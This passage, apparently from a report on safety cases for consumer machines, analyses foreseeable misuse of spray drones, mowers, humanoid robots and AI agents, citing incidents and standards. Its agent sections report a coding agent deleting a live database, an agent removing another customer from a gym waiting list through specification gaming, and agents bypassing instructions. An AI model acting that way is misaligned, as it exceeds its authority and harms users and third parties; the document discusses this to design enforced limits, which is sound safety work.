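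| Stage | What a hurried or untrained person might do | Possible harm | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up the app | Fly on another person's account | Checks on training miss the person flying | Accident in Jiangsu, 2019 |
| Mapping | Merge two fields to save time | The route crosses a path that people use | Accident in Jiangsu, 2019 |
| Filling the tank | Reach past the propellers while the drone is live | Cut hands | Guess, supported by finger injuries from other drones |
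| Spraying | Switch off obstacle avoidance | The drone hits someone its radar has detected | Accident in Jiangsu, 2019 |
| Spraying | Carry on when a crop-spraying aeroplane arrives | Collision in the air | Pilots' reports of unsafe encounters |
| Between jobs | Lift a person | A fall or a propeller strike | Chongqing, 2025 |
| After a crash | Pull the drone off a power line with a pole | Electrocution | US emergency department records |
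| Cleaning | Leave the battery connected | The propellers start unexpectedly | Guess |
| Resale | Hand the drone over with no manual and the old settings | The new owner does not know which safeguards are off | Guess |

Each entry describes what a person does, without calling it careless or negligent. This matters because an engineer can look for a safeguard against "merges two fields to save time", whereas "operator negligence" suggests only a warning label. Each entry then becomes a hazardous scenario in the safety case, and the writer has to analyse it like any other.

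ISO's draft has designers decide which entries matter most by estimating how severe and how probable the harm is. The probability depends on how often people are exposed to the hazard, how often the dangerous event occurs, and whether anyone could then avoid or limit the harm. Designers must consider the worst realistic harm, even if it is unlikely. Pulling a drone off a live wire, for example, is presumably rare but can be fatal, while reselling a drone without its manual may be common but does no harm by itself.

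An entry stays on the list even if a warning or training course addresses it. The draft requires designers to allow for the relatively low reliability of training and other measures that depend on the user. It also forbids them to use warnings in place of safer design or physical safeguards.

The procedure also suits AI agents, although the standard was not written for them. ISO 12100 defines harm as injury or damage to health, not damage to property, domestic animals or the environment. According to a note in the draft, the same process can be equally effective for those other risks. The maker of a spray drone therefore has to add pesticide drifting on to a neighbour's crops to the list of harms, and the maker of an agent has to add lost files and mistaken payments. An office worker might install an agent without being qualified to set it up, give it an administrator's password because the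 restricted account kept failing, or leave it running after moving to another job. "Path of least resistance" also describes the people who turned on automatic approval because they faced hundreds of permission prompts.

### The person lifted over an orchard

In December 2025, a drone operator in Fengjie County, Chongqing, used an agricultural drone to lift a person up a hillside in a citrus orchard, more than 10 metres above the ground. DroneXL, a drone news site, reports that DJI found the violation through its own inspections. The operator lost their agricultural pilot's certificate on March 19, 2026, and was barred from reapplying for a year.

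DroneXL explains that a spray drone's flight controls are designed for liquid spread evenly across its tanks, but a passenger's weight shifts unpredictably. If the drone goes out of control, the passenger could die from the fall or from hitting a propeller.

The procedure could have predicted this misuse. Orchards on steep hills are tiring to climb, and the drone lifts heavy things. Xinhua reports that one of the models DJI announced in November 2025, a month before the incident, was for both spraying orchards and transporting agricultural materials. Someone who sees a drone carry sacks of fertiliser up a slope may well think of riding it. DroneXL had also covered a video from Pará, Brazil, in which a man tried to ride a DJI agricultural drone, and it calls such acts a predictable consequence of giving powerful machines to a fast-growing group of operators.

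Zheng was certified, and DJI's courses warn pilots that they can lose their certificates for endangering people. A safety case that relied on training to prevent this misuse would have been wrong here, though one incident can't show how many other pilots the warning deterred.

The penalty came about three months after the flight, so at best it deters other people. DJI could impose it only because the Chinese state has delegated the certification of agricultural drone pilots to a DJI affiliate. In the United States, only the Federal Aviation Administration can revoke a pilot's certificate, so a maker that sells worldwide cannot count on the same deterrent everywhere.

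### The XAG accident

On June 29, 2019, a spray drone made by XAG, another large Chinese manufacturer, hit an elderly woman in Baoying County, Jiangsu. She went to hospital and was out of danger a week later. XAG (2019) published its findings at that time, based on evidence from the site, the flight logs and the local police.

The operator had bought the drone in April, had no training or operator's certificate, and was flying it on another person's account. To save trouble, they had merged two fields into one on the map, so the area to be sprayed included the ridge between the fields. They switched off obstacle avoidance before take-off and did not check that the area was clear. The drone was flying at 6 metres per second, 1.5 metres above the ground, when it hit the woman on the ridge. Its forward radar was detecting obstacles normally, but the drone did not stop because avoidance was switched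 off.

XAG concluded that safety in the field still depends heavily on the operator, who must always stay alert. But at 6 metres per second, a drone covers 30 metres in five seconds, so an operator who glanced down at a phone would have had little time to notice the woman and react.

XAG's account may be factually correct and still leave out part of the cause. XAG doesn't say why the operator switched off obstacle avoidance. If it often stopped the drone for tall weeds, the operator had the kind of incentive that ISO tells designers to look for. The software also allowed the drone to take off with avoidance disabled, accepted a merged field with a ridge running through it, and did not establish who was flying. This doesn't prove that the design was defective, since there may be good reasons to let farmers switch avoidance off. But XAG can change these aspects of the design, and a report that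 covers only the operator's mistakes gives it no reason to examine them.

The choice of cause affects the remedy. XAG said it was improving its management system and its training programme. This operator had taken no training, so a better programme would not have helped unless the drone had been designed not to fly for untrained people.

### Power lines

Short accident reports can leave out even the cause of an accident, as two Aviation Safety Network entries from Australia do. *Accident DJI, Thursday 16 January 2025* (2025) describes a drone in Queensland that struck a power line while spraying and then hit the ground. *Accident DJI, Tuesday 18 November 2025* (2025) describes the same sequence in New South Wales. Both entries are based on data from the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB).

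A powerline strike does not always mean that the operator failed to notice the wires. Carter Capner Law's *RPAS Strikes Powerline During Agricultural Spraying* (2026), an entry in the law firm's accident feed, describes a third strike, near Goulburn in August 2026, in which the drone stopped responding to its controls before it hit the line. If the entry had mentioned only the collision, this strike would have looked just like the other two.

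Loss of control or power also occurred in accidents that involved no wires. The drone in Aviation Safety Network's *Accident XAG, Tuesday 20 May 2025* (2025) stopped responding and crashed in Tasmania. The one in Aviation Safety Network's *Accident XAG, Monday 18 November 2024* (2024) lost power before crashing. Carter Capner Law (2026) lists another loss of power, north-west of Moree, under the official category for engine and power system failures. These descriptions suggest technical faults, but users can cause such faults too, for example by neglecting a battery or flying beyond radio range. The maker needs the flight logs to tell whether the user caused the fault. It should put both "did not see the wire" and "could not steer away from the wire" on its list.

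Users can still be hurt after a drone crashes, when they try to retrieve it. In *Drone Injuries and Safety Recommendations*, Gorucu and Ampatzidis found one death among the US emergency department cases they examined. The person was electrocuted while trying to retrieve a drone from power lines with a metal pole. Another patient suffered electrical burns while retrieving a drone caught in wires. Gorucu and Ampatzidis advise against trying to retrieve a drone tangled in a power line.

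Going through every stage of use, including recovery after a failure, reveals this misuse. An engineer who considered only the flight would miss it, because the drone has already stopped. It is easy to see why people do it, since the drone is expensive and just out of reach, and many may not realise that a metal pole can carry the current to them.

### What injury and accident counts can show

Gorucu and Ampatzidis estimate that US emergency departments treated about 4,250 drone injuries from 2015 to 2020, although their description of the data ends at 2019. People under 18 suffered 21% of these injuries. About 72% of all the injuries were cuts. The hands and arms were hurt most often, mostly the fingers. Most patients went home after treatment.

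These numbers are useful for finding hazards but are weak evidence about spray drones today. The estimate covers all drones and comes from 89 cases at a sample of hospitals, so each case represents nearly 50 injuries on average. The injury database had no code for drones, so the researchers searched for the word "drone" among injuries involving toy vehicles. An injury from a large farm machine might well have been filed elsewhere. The drones have also changed. Caixin Global reports that DJI's and XAG's flagship spray drones in 2025 both had a maximum take-off weight of 149.9 kilograms, just below the weight at which Chinese rules require a flight operating certificate.

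*Recreational Drone-Related Injuries in Children* (Khan and Brown, 2021) examined 26 cases from the same database between 2010 and 2019. The head and face were the most common sites of injury, at 58%. In Gorucu and Ampatzidis's sample, which included adults, 24% of injuries were to the head. Both samples are small, but given the difference, designers have reason to consider injuries to a child's head as well as to an operator's fingers.

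To know how dangerous spraying is, an engineer has to divide the number of accidents by a measure of exposure, such as hours flown. If a country records two power-line strikes in a year, that is one every 5,000 hours if its spray drones flew 10,000 hours, but one every 500,000 if they flew a million. The Australian entries don't include hours flown. Fleet size is a poor substitute. DJI Agriculture (2026) reports more than 600,000 of its drones in use in over 100 countries, but one drone may spray every day of the season while another goes unused.

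Trends can mislead for the same reason. AVweb's *Ag Aircraft Drone Encounters Increased In 2025 Season* (2026) describes a US industry survey in which the share of crop-spraying aircraft operators who reported an unsafe encounter with a drone rose from 11% in 2023 to 20% in 2025. Over the same period, the area US farmers treated by drone grew from 3.7 million to 16.4 million acres, according to the American Farm Bureau Federation's *Drones Taking Off in Ag*. The area grew faster than the share of operators reporting an encounter, so encounters per acre may have fallen. The survey doesn't show whether they did, because it counts an operator with ten encounters the same as an operator with one, and some of the drones may not have been spraying.

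The survey is still good evidence that the hazard belongs on the list. Drone operators must give way, and the trade association that ran the survey says that pilots spraying ten feet above the ground at up to 140 mph find it extremely difficult to see a drone. It advises drone operators to listen to the radio frequency that agricultural pilots use, but a smallholder who has just bought a drone may not know that the frequency exists.

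Changes in reporting rules also make trends harder to interpret. According to *Sector safety performance*, from Australia's aviation regulator CASA, drones accounted for around 1% of all aviation occurrences reported to the ATSB between 2015 and 2024. New reporting rules took effect in September 2021, so a rise or fall across that date may reflect the rules as much as any change in flying.

A record of few or no accidents does not prove that a product is safe, and ISO's draft tells designers not to assume that it does. If a new drone flies 1,000 hours without an accident, and accidents occur independently at a constant rate, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per 1,000 hours at 95% confidence. (This limit is roughly three divided by the hours flown.) If 600,000 drones each flew 100 hours a year at that rate, there would be 180,000 accidents a year. The maker therefore needs to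 know what users do and how long they fly, as well as how many accidents they report.

### Misuse that seems too reckless to plan for

A maker might object that it cannot answer for someone who hangs from a drone. It might argue that the person chose the risk, that every manual forbids it, and that more restrictions would make the product worse for careful users. ISO's second draft partly supports this view by excluding from risk assessment any misuse that is "illegal or not readily predictable human behaviour". This exclusion was only a note in the earlier draft, reproduced in ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), but is in the main text of the second.

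Excluding unpredictable behaviour is reasonable, because nobody can list it in advance, but excluding illegal behaviour is much harder to defend. Read literally, that exclusion would remove both of the best-documented cases here. Lifting a person broke Chinese drone regulations, and XAG says that those regulations required its customer to have training and a certificate. Yet flying without a certificate is among the easiest kinds of misuse to predict. The law also varies between countries, so the same act could be on the list in one market but not in another. The definition in the 2010 edition is better for a safety case, because it depends only on whether the behaviour is readily predictable.

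The argument that users accept the risk also does not cover bystanders. The woman on the ridge in Jiangsu had not switched off a sensor or borrowed an account. Even if the operator deserved all the blame, a safety case that left out the operator's behaviour would have understated the risk to her.

Some misuse belongs outside the list. In March 2026, Chinese authorities accused a hobbyist of flying a drone above 8,000 metres after using software to crack its altitude limits and no-fly zones and altering its hardware (City News Service, *Drone Hobbyist Accused of 8,000m Illegal Flights*, 2026). This took technical skill and a determined effort to defeat the design. A workable test for inclusion is whether an ordinary user could do it with the product as sold, while trying to get a job done or save time. Lifting a person up a hill and merging two fields meet that test, but the 8,000-metre flight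 does not. However, if someone released a free app that removed the limits in one tap, novices would use it, and the maker would have to add it to the list.

After listing a misuse, the maker may find that limits built into the drone would stop most cases cheaply, or that no practical safeguard exists and the remaining risk is small enough to accept. A reviewer can check the reasoning in either case, but only if the misuse is listed. Listing it does not commit the maker to preventing it whatever the expense, and legal liability is a separate matter.

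The decision is becoming more pressing in the case of carrying people. Caixin Global's *DJI Enters Heavy-Lift Drone Market With 200-Kilogram Payload Models* (2026) reports that DJI launched two transport drones in 2026 that can each carry 200 kilograms, which is more than almost any person weighs. The cheaper one costs about $14,500. A weight limit could stop a small drone from lifting an adult, but it wouldn't work on a drone built to carry heavier loads. The maker would need another way to tell a person from a sack of fertiliser, or would have to explain in the safety case why it accepts the risk.

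## Limiting what the system can do

Once the maker has a list of foreseeable misuse, it has to decide what to do about each entry. Safety engineers follow an order of preference, which ISO 12100 sets out for machinery in three steps:

1. Remove the hazard, or make it smaller, by changing the design.
2. Put guards or protective devices between people and whatever hazard is left.
3. Warn and instruct people about the risk that remains after that.

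A mower's maker could fit short, light blades that carry less energy, then add a deep cover and a sensor that stops the blades, and use the manual to warn parents about the remaining danger. Light blades reduce the danger whoever owns the mower. The sensor protects people only while it works and nobody has disabled it, and the warning helps only if parents read it and remember it when the mower is in use. A maker that sells to novices can't enforce rules as an employer can, so it has more reason to rely on measures near the top of the list, such as light blades.

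Operating limits can belong to any of the three steps, depending on what keeps the system inside them. Suppose a maker states in its safety case that a household robot never travels faster than one metre a second. If the motor cannot turn the wheels any faster, the maker has removed the hazard of higher speeds. If software holds back a stronger motor, the limit is a guard, which can fail or be switched off. If the limit depends on the user following an instruction in the manual to select "slow" indoors, it is only a warning. A reviewer has to find out which case applies before giving the limit any credit.

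### Force, speed and weight in the home

The harm a robot does by running into someone depends largely on its kinetic energy, which is half its mass times the square of its speed. A 20-kilogram robot moving at one metre a second has 10 joules. Halving its mass reduces this to 5 joules, while halving its speed reduces it to 2.5. A lower speed is therefore often the easiest improvement, though, unlike a lighter frame, it can be undone by a software update.

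Speed limits do little to prevent trapping injuries, because a slow arm can still crush a finger against a table, so the robot also needs a limit on force. ISO/TS 15066, a specification for industrial robots that work beside people, suggests a maximum of 140 newtons when a robot traps a hand and 65 newtons (about the weight of a 6.6-kilogram object) when it traps a face. These figures are for adults in workplaces, so a maker needs separate evidence before applying them to a toddler or a frail 90-year-old.

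Force limits can conflict with a robot's job. Lifting a five-kilogram bag of shopping takes about 50 newtons, but helping an adult out of a bath might take several hundred. A robot that can do the second job is strong enough to hurt someone, so its maker can't rely on weak motors for safety. The maker could add sensors along the arm and let the software use full force only during a lift, or decide that the robot will not lift people.

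A robot's operating limits would have to cover what it carries as well as how much force it uses. In *What "Safe Robot" Means*, Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) imagine humanoid robots bringing coffee to care home residents in 2036. A robot that meets every force limit could still scald someone, so its limits might, for example, allow hot drinks only in cups with lids.

The main international standard for these machines is ISO 13482 (2014), which covers personal care robots, including mobile robots that fetch and carry, wearable robots that help people to walk, and robots that carry a person. It excludes toys, medical devices, flying robots and anything faster than 20 kilometres an hour. The standard applies the same three-step order to hazards such as collisions and loss of stability, but leaves many of the numerical limits to the maker's risk assessment. A reviewer therefore can't learn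 how hard a robot's arm can squeeze from the fact that it complies with ISO 13482. The safety case has to give that figure and explain why it is low enough for the people in the house.

Research may not help the maker much with this. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, fewer dealt with standards, and researchers' use of the key safety standards lags behind the technology.

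### The mower blade and the child

IEC 60335-2-107, the international safety standard for robot mowers, includes tests of how quickly the blade stops and whether it can reach a foot-shaped probe. Both tests matter because a blade that stops quickly after someone lifts the mower may still not stop in time when the mower drives into a child.

As a plausible example, suppose the blade's path begins 15 centimetres behind the front edge of the cover and the mower travels at half a metre a second. A foot that slips under the edge will meet the blade in 0.3 seconds, so a blade that takes two seconds to stop will not stop in time. The mower has to detect the foot and stop moving within 0.3 seconds, or the cover has to be low enough to keep the foot out. The low cover is more dependable, but it will catch on long grass and bumps.

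The shape of the probe determines what the test proves. A standing child's shoe is tall and firm, so it will probably push the cover back and trigger the collision sensor. A crawling baby's hand is flat and soft and may slide under the cover without triggering it, as may the arm of a child lying on the grass. A maker that claims its mower is safe around children needs tests for all of these positions, including on slopes and rough ground, where the cover may ride higher than on a laboratory floor.

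Even if the mower stops in time in all 60 trials, its true failure rate could be as high as about 5% (at 95% confidence), by the same rule of three that applies to accident-free flying hours. That may be good enough for a mower that seldom meets a child, but it doesn't show that the blade will never touch one.

### Why a falling humanoid is dangerous

Most household robots become safer when they stop, but a two-legged robot may fall over and cause damage with its weight, even if its motors are switched off.

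Limiting a humanoid's walking speed hardly affects the energy of a fall, which is the robot's mass times gravity times the height its centre of mass drops. The centre of mass of a 60-kilogram, 1.7-metre humanoid might be 0.9 metres above the floor when it stands and 0.1 metres when it lies flat. A fall through that 0.8 metres releases 60 × 9.8 × 0.8, or about 470 joules. The same robot walking at one metre a second has 30 joules of kinetic energy, so a fall releases nearly sixteen times as much energy as a collision at that speed involves.

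If the robot topples like a rigid pole, its head hits the floor at about 7 metres a second, or 25 kilometres an hour. This speed is the square root of three times gravity times the height. A real robot has joints and may crumple, which would change these figures, and only part of the energy would go into a person underneath, but that is still easily enough to be dangerous to a small child. There is also little time to get out of the way, because a pole of this height that starts with a lean of six degrees hits the floor in a little over a second.

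A smaller robot hits with much less energy when it falls. If the maker halves every dimension and keeps the same materials, the robot has an eighth of the mass and half as far to fall, so the energy is a sixteenth as large, or about 29 joules. But that robot would be 85 centimetres tall, which is lower than most kitchen worktops. A wide wheeled base with the batteries at the bottom removes most of the risk of toppling and allows a taller robot, but it can't climb stairs. If the maker keeps the legs and the height, the remaining safeguards include padding, software that folds the knees during a fall, and keeping the robot more than its own height away from people. Keeping that distance is impossible in a narrow kitchen or when the robot is handing someone a drink.

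No one yet knows how often humanoids will fall in homes. Rachman and colleagues point out that a strong wind might knock over a state-of-the-art one. They calculate that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and gets 99% of them right still makes 100 mistakes a day. If one mistake in 10,000 ended in a fall, a robot would fall about once every 100 days, which its owner might tolerate. The article cites a projection that makers will ship around 82,000 humanoids in 2026, up from about 2,500 in 2024. At the same rate, those robots would fall about 820 times a day in total. Many of them will not go to homes, but the safety case has to cover falls across the whole fleet, not only those a single owner would notice.

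### No-fly zones that became warnings

Geofencing can limit where a drone flies by comparing its GPS position with a map of restricted areas. DJI introduced its system in 2013 and at first used it to enforce the restrictions. According to Hunterbrook's *China’s DJI, World’s Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports*, a DJI drone could not take off inside a no-fly zone. If it reached the edge of one in flight, it slowed down and hovered. If it got inside, it landed automatically, and the pilot could steer it sideways but not make it climb.

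On January 13, 2025, DJI turned these zones into warnings for most of its consumer and enterprise drones in the United States. It had begun the same change in the UK and several EU countries a year earlier. The app now alerts people who fly near controlled airspace but does not stop the drone. This change moved the safeguard from the second step in the order of preference to the third.

DJI (2025) explains the change by noting that there were few formal rules for drones when it designed the system. Aviation authorities have since published their own maps of restricted areas, and they hold the operator responsible for obeying them. Many drones also broadcast their identity and position through Remote ID, which makes it easier for the police to find an offender. Moore, in *DJI replaces geofences with advisories*, notes that the announcement came ten days after a US government notice that could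 lead to a ban on DJI's drones. The timing made some people suspect retaliation, which DJI denied.

DJI's reasons are relevant to who is to blame for a violation, but they matter less to a safety case. Remote ID helps the authorities after the drone has entered the zone. It may deter someone who knows the rules, but not a novice who has never heard of them. The alert could help that novice if they notice and understand it. Drivers and office workers often get used to alerts, so the maker would have to measure how many people turn back.

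The evidence doesn't show how much the change reduced safety. The enforced zones didn't stop every violation. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* reports that the National Football League recorded a dozen drones in restricted airspace near its stadiums in 2017 and more than 2,800 in the 2023 season, when DJI still enforced its zones in the US. But the 2023 figure includes drones of all makes and leaves out flights that the zones prevented, and better detection may explain some of the rise. Later, during the 2026 World Cup, US authorities seized drones and arrested people for flying too close to events. *Drone seizures and arrests for flying too close to World Cup events* (Skores, 2026) describes a Texas man who faced charges after trying to film a church in Houston. A geofence might have prevented some of these flights, but arrest records can't show which ones.

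A geofence also protects only the fixed areas on its map, so it may not prevent a collision with something that moves, such as an aircraft. On January 8, 2025, five days before the US change, a DJI drone collided with a firefighting aircraft in California and put it temporarily out of service. Moore notes that the aircraft's route that day appears to have stayed outside the restricted airspace around the fires, so a geofence may have made no difference.

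For a spray drone, the most important boundary is usually the edge of the field, which the user draws. In the XAG accident in Jiangsu, the drone stayed inside its boundary because the operator's merged map included the ridge where the woman was. A safety case that relies on a geofence therefore needs evidence about the maps novices draw as well as how accurately the drone follows them.

DJI's change also shows that software limits can disappear after sale. A safety case that listed the enforced zones as a safeguard in December 2024 would have needed revising a month later, even though the drones were the same.

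### Replacing the pilot with an organisation

US regulators have proposed relying on limits of this kind in place of a trained pilot. Most commercial drone operators in the US must currently keep the drone in sight or apply for a waiver. Part 108, a rule the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed in August 2025, would allow routine flights beyond visual line of sight, including for agriculture.

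The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes two positions that the proposal requires. An operations supervisor is responsible for overall safety and for making sure everyone is properly trained. A flight coordinator oversees the drone and intervenes if necessary. Neither needs a pilot's certificate. DLA Piper (2025) explains that coordinators would give high-level commands through an automated system instead of controlling the drone directly. The FAA, quoted in DroneXL (2025), argues that pilots' role has shrunk as drones have become more autonomous, and that the industry increasingly relies on technology to keep flights safe.

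In return, the FAA would limit what the drone can do. It would have to stay at or below 400 feet, take off from a designated site with controlled access, and fly in an area the FAA had approved. It could not fly over large open-air gatherings, and the restrictions would increase with the number of people living below. It could weigh no more than 1,320 pounds, including its load. The manufacturer would have to test it against industry standards and set its operating limits, and the operator would have to report losses of control and certain malfunctions.

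This approach deals well with overriding, because a coordinator who only has to choose "land" or "return" may do better in an emergency than a pilot who is out of practice. But somebody still has to configure the operation by identifying hazards along the route, checking radio coverage and deciding what the drone will do if it loses contact. A large spraying company can give that work to a specialist. On a smallholding, the accountable organisation may be one farmer with a new drone, who would be responsible for their own training. In that case, the proposal would remove the certificate without putting a more competent person in charge.

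Farm operators have reasons to like the proposal anyway. Agri-Pulse reports that agricultural drone operators had obtained more than 1,700 operator certificates by August 2025 through individual exemptions, a system the head of the US drone maker Hylio called "very narrow and tedious". DJI objects to the requirement for simplified controls. Its *Part 108 Can Unlock BVLOS. Let's Make Sure It Works For Everyone* (2025) argues that most of today's drones would not qualify because people fly them by hand, and that inspectors and emergency services often need to switch between automatic and manual flight. DJI has an obvious interest, since another part of the proposal would exclude its drones because they come from China. Its point about manual control is still reasonable, because removing the controls to protect novices also prevents experts from using them.

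A more serious problem is that some limits depend on the wrong measurement. CSIS explains that the proposal requires drones to detect aircraft that don't broadcast their position only in certain busy airspace and over the most densely populated areas. Population density helps predict how many people a falling drone might hit, but it is a poor guide to how many aircraft are nearby. Farmland, for example, has few people but many aeroplanes flying just above the crops in the spraying season.

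Spray pilots have made the same complaint from experience. Paul Deal, a pilot in North Dakota, said in a comment quoted by Agri-Pulse that certain drones within 50 feet of features like power lines and railway tracks would not need collision-avoidance equipment and would have right of way over crop-spraying aircraft. About half the land his company sprays has at least one such feature. Some drone manufacturers want more crewed aircraft to broadcast their position, but private pilots' organisations say that many older aircraft can't reasonably carry the equipment. CSIS recommends requiring drones to detect aircraft independently wherever there is a meaningful risk of meeting one that doesn't broadcast.

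The FAA may have changed some of this. It asked for more comments on right of way in January 2026 and sent the final rule to the White House for review on July 10. The rule's contents were not yet public then (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). The rule was still under review on December 3, four days before the legal deadline for publishing it (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). Until the final rule appears, a writer who relies on the proposal should record it as an assumption.

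### What an AI agent has permission to do

The maker of an AI agent can reduce the hazard by limiting the agent's access, much as the maker of a physical machine can reduce its weight or the size of its blade. An agent that cannot open the payroll file cannot leak it, no matter what it misunderstands or how inattentive its user is.

In May 2026, six government security agencies from five countries issued joint advice, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. They suggest that organisations consider dropping a low-value process instead of giving it to an agent. An office worker who wants an agent to compile a weekly report could first check whether anyone reads it. For the remaining tasks, the agencies recommend giving the agent only the access it needs, for as short a time as possible. Their examples of excessive access include a calendar assistant that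 can see everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

Another of their examples shows how broad access lets a careless or malicious request cause damage. An organisation lets an agent write to any part of the file system so that it can install software updates. Someone asks it to install an update and "clean up the firewall logs", and it deletes the logs. If the agent had been able to write only to the folders that updates change, it would have installed the update but could not have deleted the logs. Similarly, the coding agent that deleted a company's live database had an access token that allowed far more than the company intended.

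The agencies wrote for organisations with security staff. An office worker who installs an agent without help is unlikely to list the folders it may use, so the maker has to provide narrow permissions ready-made. The maker also has to fit those permissions to the task. "Access to email" is one permission on many consent screens, but reading messages, drafting replies, sending them and deleting the archive have very different consequences.

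Narrow permissions are most effective when something other than the AI model enforces them. An instruction such as "never delete records" depends on the model following it, and the agencies caution that agents may bypass such instructions to achieve their objectives. A maker can instead give the agent an account that has no permission to delete records. The agencies recommend constraints that the agent cannot override, permission checks at every action, not only at startup, and a rule that the agent may not change its own privileges.

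### The gym's waiting list

The agent that took another customer off an Australian gym's waiting list did so without its user's approval, but apparently neither the user nor the maker had forbidden this in a way that the system enforced. ASD describes the agent's behaviour as "specification gaming", in which an agent achieves the literal objective through a shortcut that conflicts with what the user intended.

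The security agencies recommend explicit "do-not-do" rules. These work well for acts that everyone can predict, such as sending money to a new account, but they cover only what their author thought of beforehand. A rule such as "never change another person's booking" would have been simple to write, but few people setting up an assistant to book a gym class would think of waiting lists.

A list of permitted actions doesn't have this weakness. If the agent could only view the timetable, join or leave a class for its own user, and join or leave a waiting list for its own user, it could not have removed anyone else, even though nobody had considered the possibility. It also could not do harmless things that the list leaves out, like changing the user's phone number. For a maker that sells to novices, this is usually a good tradeoff, because people soon complain about a missing function and the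 maker can then decide whether to add it, while they often learn about a missing ban only after someone has been harmed.

The gym's software could also have prevented the incident by blocking one customer's session from changing another's booking. ASD advises organisations that run online services to expect agents to find and exploit such weaknesses. But the agent's maker can't count on websites having these safeguards, because the agent will visit thousands of sites that the maker has never tested.

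### Spending caps and reversible actions

Some limits reduce the harm a mistake causes without preventing the mistake. A spending cap is the simplest, although the joint guidance does not mention one. The cap has to apply to the total as well as to each purchase, since an agent with a $50 limit per purchase could spend $1,000 in twenty purchases. Having the bank or card company enforce the cap is also safer than relying on the agent to keep count. A $100 prepaid card, for example, limits the loss to $100 even if the agent miscounts its spending.

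Most spending caps would allow small unwanted purchases, such as the $25 lounge pass in Yan's experiment. An agent could also commit its user to a large sum without paying anything up front, by starting a free trial that renews for a year or by reserving a hotel room with a cancellation fee. The maker can prevent such commitments by banning subscriptions and contracts, or by requiring approval for any agreement to pay later.

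Reversible actions limit harm in a similar way. The agent can move files to a recycling bin instead of deleting them, save an email as a draft or delay sending it for ten minutes, and keep a copy of any document before editing it. The agencies recommend classifying an agent's actions by reversibility as well as by likelihood and impact, and requiring human approval for high-impact steps such as deleting critical records. They add that the designer or operator, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

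But an action is only reversible in practice if someone notices the mistake in time. A bin that empties itself after 30 days does not help a user who first looks for a deleted file in the third month. Undoing an action may also not undo its effects. Even if the gym's agent had been able to put the other customer back on the waiting list, somebody else might have taken the free place in the meantime. And some actions cannot be reversed at all. Once an agent has sent a medical record to the wrong person, deleting the message from the sender's account does not undo the disclosure.

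### What happens at the limit

The maker of a system needs to decide what it will do when it reaches a limit. It is usually best for the system to check before it starts a task. A robot can test a load with a gentle tug and leave it down if it is too heavy, which is safer than finding out with the load at shoulder height. DJI's old system likewise prevented drones from taking off inside a restricted zone. An agent can check that it has permission for every step of a job before starting, so that it doesn't stop with half the files moved.

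A system that reaches a limit in the middle of a task needs room to react. A drone flying at 6 metres a second that can slow down by 2 metres a second every second needs 9 metres to stop. If its GPS position could be wrong by 3 metres, the software has to start braking at least 12 metres before the boundary, and earlier in a tailwind. If the maker sets the software limit exactly at the legal boundary, the drone will cross the boundary before it stops.

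Stopping immediately isn't always right. DJI let people steer a drone sideways while it was landing inside a zone, presumably because the ground below might be a road or a crowd. For each limit, the maker has to specify a response that is safe wherever the system might be when it reaches that limit.

The joint guidance recommends that agents stop and refer the matter to a person when the situation is uncertain. A useful referral explains what the agent was trying to do, what stopped it and what it has already changed. In the gym case, it might have read "The class is full. Shall I join the waiting list?" Above all, the agent must not try to get around the limit to reach its goal. If it can't open a folder, it should not search for an administrator's password. A tester can check this by blocking the obvious route to a goal, leaving an improper one open, and counting how often the agent takes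 it.

If an agent asks for help 50 times a day, the requests become routine and people stop reading them. The maker should therefore set limits that ordinary work rarely reaches, and treat frequent referrals as a sign that a limit is in the wrong place.

### Lost usefulness and workarounds

Every limit prevents some harmless actions along with the harmful ones. If it gets in the way too often, people will remove it, as many Claude Code users did with permission prompts. A safety case overestimates the protection a limit provides if it assumes that everyone will keep the limit on.

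A looser limit can prevent more accidents than a strict one if fewer users switch it off. Suppose a group of farm drones would have 100 accidents a year without any limit, spread evenly among their users. A strict limit prevents 90% of accidents when it is on, but 30% of users switch it off. That leaves 30 accidents among those users and 7 among the others, or 37 in all. A looser limit prevents only 70% of accidents when it is on, but just 5% of users switch it off. That leaves 5 accidents among those users and 28.5 among the others, or about 34 in all.

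Assuming that both groups are equally accident-prone probably overstates the benefit of the strict limit. People who switch off a safeguard may be in more of a hurry or work in more crowded places. If the 30% who switched off the strict limit would have had 60 of the 100 accidents, 64 accidents remain. The maker therefore needs to know who disables the limit and where, as well as how many people do.

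Offering a legitimate exception can reduce workarounds. In 2015, DJI announced that people with verified accounts could temporarily unlock some of its restricted zones, because many drones are used for authorised work there (quoted in Fortune, 2015). A temporary exception is better than a permanent switch because the limit returns automatically. It also leaves a record of who asked for it. But the operator in Jiangsu was flying on another person's account, so an exception for trained people also needs a reliable check on who is flying.

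Another way is to make the limit more precise. If farmers turn off obstacle avoidance because tall weeds keep stopping the drone, a better sensor that ignores weeds but still detects people removes their reason for doing so. The maker could also let farmers reduce the sensitivity but not turn avoidance off. Both options cost more than a warning on the screen, and the sensor has to meet the same standard of evidence as any other safeguard.

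Determined users will sometimes defeat even a well-designed limit, and this is getting easier. In October 2026, DJI warned of a pirated copy of its flight app that lets drones take off in no-fly zones and can switch off Remote ID (Seyfferth, 2026, *DJI warnt vor einer Raubkopie seiner Drohnen-App, die Flugverbote aushebelt*). Novices can install an app, so makers now have reason to treat such tampering as foreseeable misuse. The pirated app also weakens the argument for replacing enforced zones with warnings, because that argument relies partly on Remote ID to identify offenders.

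A limit can be useful even if there is a way around it. Most novices who fly into restricted airspace by accident would not look for a pirated app first, so an enforced zone would still stop them. The maker should estimate the benefit separately for these novices and for people trying to get around the limit, because for the second group it may be close to zero.

How much usefulness is worth giving up depends partly on who bears the risk. A householder might reasonably accept a slightly greater chance of bruised fingers in return for a robot that can carry the shopping. The gym customer who lost a place on the waiting list got nothing from the agent's speed or convenience and was never consulted. When the harm would fall on someone like that, a user's complaint that the limit is inconvenient should count for much less.

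## Choosing default settings and managing setup

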